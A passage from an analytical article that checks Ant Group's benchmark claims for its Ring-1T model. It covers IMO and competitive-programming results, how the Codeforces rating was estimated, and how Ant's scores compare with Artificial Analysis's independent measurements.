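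Epoch AI's argument is weaker when Ring-1T is compared with other open models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 2.9 points in July. Even a bronze-level score for Ring-1T in October would be a large improvement, although the two models ran in different scaffolds and different people judged the proofs.

### What newer models have done

Ant has since claimed a gold-level result for Ring-1T's successor, Ring-2.5-1T. TMTPost's *Ant Group Open-sources World’s First Hybrid Linear Architecture Model Ring-2.5-1T* (2026) reported the model's release on 13 February 2026, and Ant Group gave its IMO 2025 score as 35 out of 42. The model card, *Ring-2.5-1T, Think Deeper, Run Further*, labels the result "self-tested". It also describes a "heavy thinking mode" that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and summarises them, similar to what Google had described for Deep Think.

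Ant kept RLVR but added rewards for the rigour of the reasoning, a change directly relevant to Ring-1T's weakness. According to the model card, a comparison of the two models' answers shows significant improvements in logical rigour and in the completeness of the written solutions. Ant doesn't say that any of Ring-1T's four solutions was wrong, but the reported improvement is consistent with the gap in Problem 1.

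Ring-2.5-1T's solutions are public, an improvement on the Ring-1T report. But the problems had been public for seven months by then, so contamination is a greater concern than it was in October. The new model also scored 105 out of 126 on the 2025 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, where gold required 78, but Ant again did the marking itself.

Other open-weight models reached the same level. DeepSeek claimed a gold-level IMO 2025 result for DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, weeks after Ring-1T's release. In March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported solutions to the first five problems from an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, roughly a thirtieth of Ring-1T's total. The model uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It ran in a scaffold that had it repeatedly write, check and revise its proofs. The paper prints all the solutions with comments from a human expert, who found some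 of them too long and noticed minor typographical errors. A trillion parameters were evidently not necessary for this result, although Nvidia's model also came out long after the solutions had appeared online.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (September 2026) is also about Nvidia's model family. The paper's prompts tell the model that if it can't finish a proof, it should give its best partial one and name the exact claim it couldn't establish. A similar instruction might have exposed the gap in Ring-1T's solution to Problem 1.

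By IMO 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu were each reporting perfect scores of 42 for their AI systems, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO organisers graded the solutions, and that the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, had to submit within a time limit and could not intervene. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other AI models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and reported a perfect score for each, but the solutions were not officially graded.

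Research mathematics is now a harder test for AI models than the IMO. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro took an early step by solving several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Mathematicians generally consider these problems relatively easy, and at least one had already appeared in a Chinese olympiad selection test.

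## How good is it at competitive programming, and do outside tests agree with Ant's numbers?

Ant also claims first place in competitive programming, where contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles within a time limit. A computer can mark these programs by running them on test cases, so the doubts about who graded the IMO proofs don't apply here. The main questions are how Ant turned the results into a rating and whether anyone else gets similar numbers.

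*Every Step Evolves* compares five models on Codeforces problems and two other programming tests. On the download page, inclusionAI also reports testing three of those models on problems from the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Codeforces percentile | LiveCodeBench | Aider | ICPC problems solved (of 12) |
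|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-1T | 2088 | 97.85 | 78.30 | 78.57 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2073 | 97.76 | 75.33 | 92.86 | not reported |
| Qwen3-235B | 2055 | 97.55 | 75.72 | 88.91 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 1918 | 86.18 | 80.60 | 95.49 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1837 | 93.47 | 70.65 | 94.36 | 3 |

### How Ant arrived at 2088

Codeforces rates people much as chess federations do. A contestant's rating rises when they finish higher than everyone's ratings predicted. The Ling team estimated Ring-1T's rating outside live contests. They gave it problems from 14 contests in Division 2, an easier tier for contestants rated below about 2100, ran its programs on test cases designed by experts, and estimated which rating matched the results.

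The team's own test cases are a possible weakness. Codeforces uses its tests to catch programs that fail on rare inputs or run too slowly. If Ant's tests catch fewer of these, some faulty programs will have passed and the ratings will be too high, though probably for all five models.

A footnote also gives the highest rating the method can produce, 2209. Codeforces calls anyone rated 2100 to 2299 a master and reserves "grandmaster" for 2400 and above, so this test can't be used to distinguish the two. Ring-1T is only 121 points below the maximum. Strong models get similar ratings near that limit because the test lacks the problems that would separate them.

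The gaps between the three open models are tiny. In the Elo formula, which underlies ratings of this kind, the chance that a contestant finishes ahead of a rival rated d points lower is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The safest reading of the Codeforces ratings is a three-way tie between Ring-1T, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3. Ring-1T's 15-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 gives it a 52% chance of finishing ahead, and its 33-point lead over Qwen3 gives it 55%. The report gives the number of runs averaged for AIME and LiveCodeBench but not for Codeforces, and it includes no margin of error. Fourteen Division 2 contests contain fewer than about a hundred problems, so solving one or two more could plausibly reverse the order.

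The lead over GPT-5 is much larger, at 170 points, which implies a 73% chance of finishing ahead. But GPT-5 has a higher rating than Gemini 2.5 Pro and a lower percentile, which is odd because a higher rating should normally mean beating a larger share of contestants. The report doesn't explain this.

Ant may have averaged the ratings and percentiles over contests, and GPT-5 may have done very badly in a couple of them. As a made-up example, suppose it reached the 98th percentile and a rating of 2100 in twelve contests, but the 15th percentile and a rating of 800 in two others. Its averages would be 86.1 and 1914, almost exactly what the table shows. GPT-5 would then usually match Ring-1T, and its low rating would come from two bad contests, perhaps caused by technical failures. Alternatively, the table may contain an error.

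In September, TechNode reported that Ring-1T-preview had scored 94.69 on Codeforces, above GPT-5. That can't be a rating on the same scale as 2088, but it makes sense as a percentile, like the figures in the percentile column.

### LiveCodeBench and Aider

LiveCodeBench collects new problems from Codeforces and two similar sites, AtCoder and LeetCode. Ant tested the models on problems from August 2024 to May 2025 and averaged four runs. Ring-1T came second with 78.30%, behind GPT-5's 80.60%, although the report calls this "a top score". It was about three points ahead of the other open models. Where a rival's developer had published a score, the Ling team reported either that score or its own measurement, whichever was higher, which can only help the rivals.

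Ring-1T came last on Aider, more than ten points behind the next model. Aider is a programming assistant that edits files on the user's computer, and its benchmark requires a model to write code and return the changes in a form the software can apply. All five models' scores are consistent with averages over 133 exercises, the size of Aider's original Python test. That would mean Ring-1T solved about 104 exercises and GPT-5 solved 127.

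These exercises are much easier than contest problems, so a lack of algorithmic skill probably doesn't explain the result. Ring-1T may have trouble with the editing format or with following instructions precisely. The report doesn't discuss the result, but it admits in general terms that the team neglected tool use, which fits that explanation.

### The ICPC World Finals

The ICPC finals took place in early September 2025, about six weeks before Ring-1T's release, so solutions had less time to reach the training data than IMO solutions had. In its test, inclusionAI gave each model three attempts per problem and had the models solve the problems directly, apparently without a scaffold such as AWorld.

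All three models solved Problems D, F and K. Ring-1T also solved J and L, while GPT-5 solved C, E and L. A difference of one problem in twelve is weak evidence of which model is better, particularly as Ring-1T solved one that GPT-5 missed. Ring-1T's two-problem lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is more encouraging, and Ring-1T also beat Gemini on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. GPT-5 finished ahead of Ring-1T here and on LiveCodeBench. Of the three contest-style tests, Ring-1T came first only on Codeforces, which is also the one with the low ceiling and the unexplained percentile.

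OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already announced far better results from the same finals. OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems within the student teams' five-hour limit, and Google DeepMind reported solving 10 with an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In OpenAI's entry, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Eleven problems were solved on the first submission, and the hardest took nine submissions. In Google's entry, several agents proposed programs, ran them and improved them.

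OpenAI says GPT-5 produced the correct solutions to 11 of the problems, but in Ant's test it solved six. The test conditions evidently mattered about as much as the model, so it is fairer to compare Ring-1T's five with GPT-5's six in the same test than with OpenAI's total of twelve. Nobody has shown how many problems Ring-1T could solve with the support GPT-5 had in OpenAI's run.

### What Artificial Analysis measured

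The main outside check on Ant's figures comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, including Ring-1T, under standard conditions. The comparison site LLMBase reproduces the company's scores, first in *Ling-1T vs Ring-1T* and later on its Ring-1T page, which is the source for the table.

| Test | Ant | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.4 | 89.3 | −4.1 |
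| LiveCodeBench | 78.3 | 64.3 | −14.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.0 | 10.2 | −5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.6 | 77.4 | −1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 80.6 | +0.1 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, so the difference there is two or three questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two scores are almost identical. Ring-1T is last of the five models on both tests in Ant's own table, so Ant did not publish only flattering results.

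AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and the gap between the two scores is a little over one question. Ant averaged 64 runs, while Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies ten. With that many runs, chance would seldom separate the two averages by more than about 3.7 points. Some difference in settings probably contributed, but the model got nearly every question right in both tests.

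Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, and a gap of nearly six points on a test that long is too large to be chance. About one question in seven includes an image, which Ring-1T can't read. If Ant left those questions out and Artificial Analysis counted them as wrong, that would account for only about two points. The grader could matter too. Until August 2026, Artificial Analysis used another language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether answers matched the official ones, and Ant doesn't name its grader.

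The 14-point gap on LiveCodeBench matters most because it concerns the skill in which Ant claims to lead. Ant and Artificial Analysis may not have used the same problems. LiveCodeBench adds problems over time, so a score depends on the date range chosen, and Artificial Analysis doesn't give one in its description of the test. Artificial Analysis also leaves out the system prompts that LiveCodeBench's creators use.

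Another possible explanation, which fits the whole table better, is that the service hosting Ring-1T for the outside tests cut off long answers. Ant gave the model a context window of 128,000 tokens, twice its native length, for AIME, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and one of 32,000 for GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Artificial Analysis got lower scores than Ant did on the first three tests and nearly identical scores on the other two. This evidence is circumstantial, though, because harder tests are also more sensitive to other differences in settings.

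The scores of Ling-1T, Ring-1T's non-reasoning counterpart, also suggest a technical problem. In LLMBase's earlier copy, Ling-1T scored 67.7% on LiveCodeBench, three points more than Ring-1T. Months of reasoning training, much of it on code, are unlikely to have made the model worse at programming puzzles. It is more plausible that Ring-1T reached its output limit before finishing its programs.

At least two of the early outside results were almost certainly faulty. The same copy gives Ring-1T 59.5% on GPQA Diamond and 0.0% on a test of reasoning over long documents, where Ling-1T got 34.7%. The later copy gives Ring-1T 77.4% and 45.7% on those tests. Since the model's weights are fixed, Artificial Analysis must have rerun or corrected them. The LiveCodeBench, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam scores are the same in both copies and may date from the first round.

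The outside LiveCodeBench result does differ from Ant's, but the gap isn't evidence that Ant inflated its score. A run with the same problems and a 128,000-token window would settle the matter. Even Ant's 78.3% is well below the 91.7% scored by Gemini 3 Pro, which came out soon afterwards and ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard*.

Ring-1T also did poorly in outside tests of practical work, consistent with its Aider result. It completed 6.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model operates a computer through typed commands, and 26.3% in τ²-Bench, a simulation of technical support. Ling-1T did slightly better on both. Ant seems to have worked on this weakness since. LLMBase lists scores of 28.8% and 92.4% on the same two tests for Ring-2.6-1T, the May 2026 successor.

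The successor's GPQA Diamond scores provide a second check on Ant's measurements. inclusionAI reports 88.27% at the model's highest reasoning setting, and Artificial Analysis reports 85.7%. Ant's number is again slightly higher, but not by enough to cause concern.

### Why the overall index fell

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an Intelligence Index. Ring-1T's score fell from 41.8 in the earlier copy to 22.8 in the later one because the formula changed.

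The first figure is the plain average of ten test scores. Applying the same formula to the later scores gives 48.2, so Ring-1T's score would have gone up. But version 4.0 of the index, introduced in January 2026, dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, on which Ring-1T had three of its four highest scores. The new version added tests of office work, factual recall and research-level physics.

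The effect is easy to see in the separate coding index, which fell from 35.8 to 16.8. The old figure is the average of LiveCodeBench, SciCode (a scientific programming test) and Terminal-Bench Hard. The new one matches a formula that leaves out LiveCodeBench and gives Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode. The SciCode score didn't change, and the Terminal-Bench score rose slightly.

When version 4.0 of the index launched, GPT-5.2 led with 51 and GLM-4.7 was the best open-weights model with 42, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Ring-1T's 22.8 on the same version is a little over half of GLM-4.7's score. Ring-1T specialized in contest problems, and the index had shifted toward other kinds of work.

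### Other tests, and what it would cost to check

Outside measurements of Ring-1T other than Artificial Analysis's are hard to find. Ant itself reported the model's 55.94% on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that the organisation runs and verifies results on its semi-private puzzles, while scores on the public ones are self-reported. Ant doesn't specify which puzzles it used. It also trained the model on visual puzzles of this kind, drawing on a public tool that generates new examples of ARC tasks. The contest permits this, but it means the score reflects preparation for the format as well as general reasoning.

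Ring-1T's trillion parameters take up two terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, so inclusionAI's example needs 32 graphics processors, which at 80 gigabytes each provide about 2.6 terabytes. All the experts have to stay in memory because the router may pick any of them for the next token. Ant also offers an 8-bit version, which needs about half as many processors but may give slightly different results.

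Renting access is much cheaper. LLMBase's earlier copy lists $2.28 per million output tokens. At that rate, repeating Ant's 64 runs of AIME would cost about $560 even if every answer filled the 128,000-token window. But the hosting service controls the settings, which may have been wrong in the outside tests. A careful check of LiveCodeBench would therefore need either private hardware or a host that confirms it provides the full window.

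Neither option is enough to reproduce the Codeforces rating of 2088. Ant would have to name the 14 contests, publish its test cases, and show how it calculated the rating from the results.
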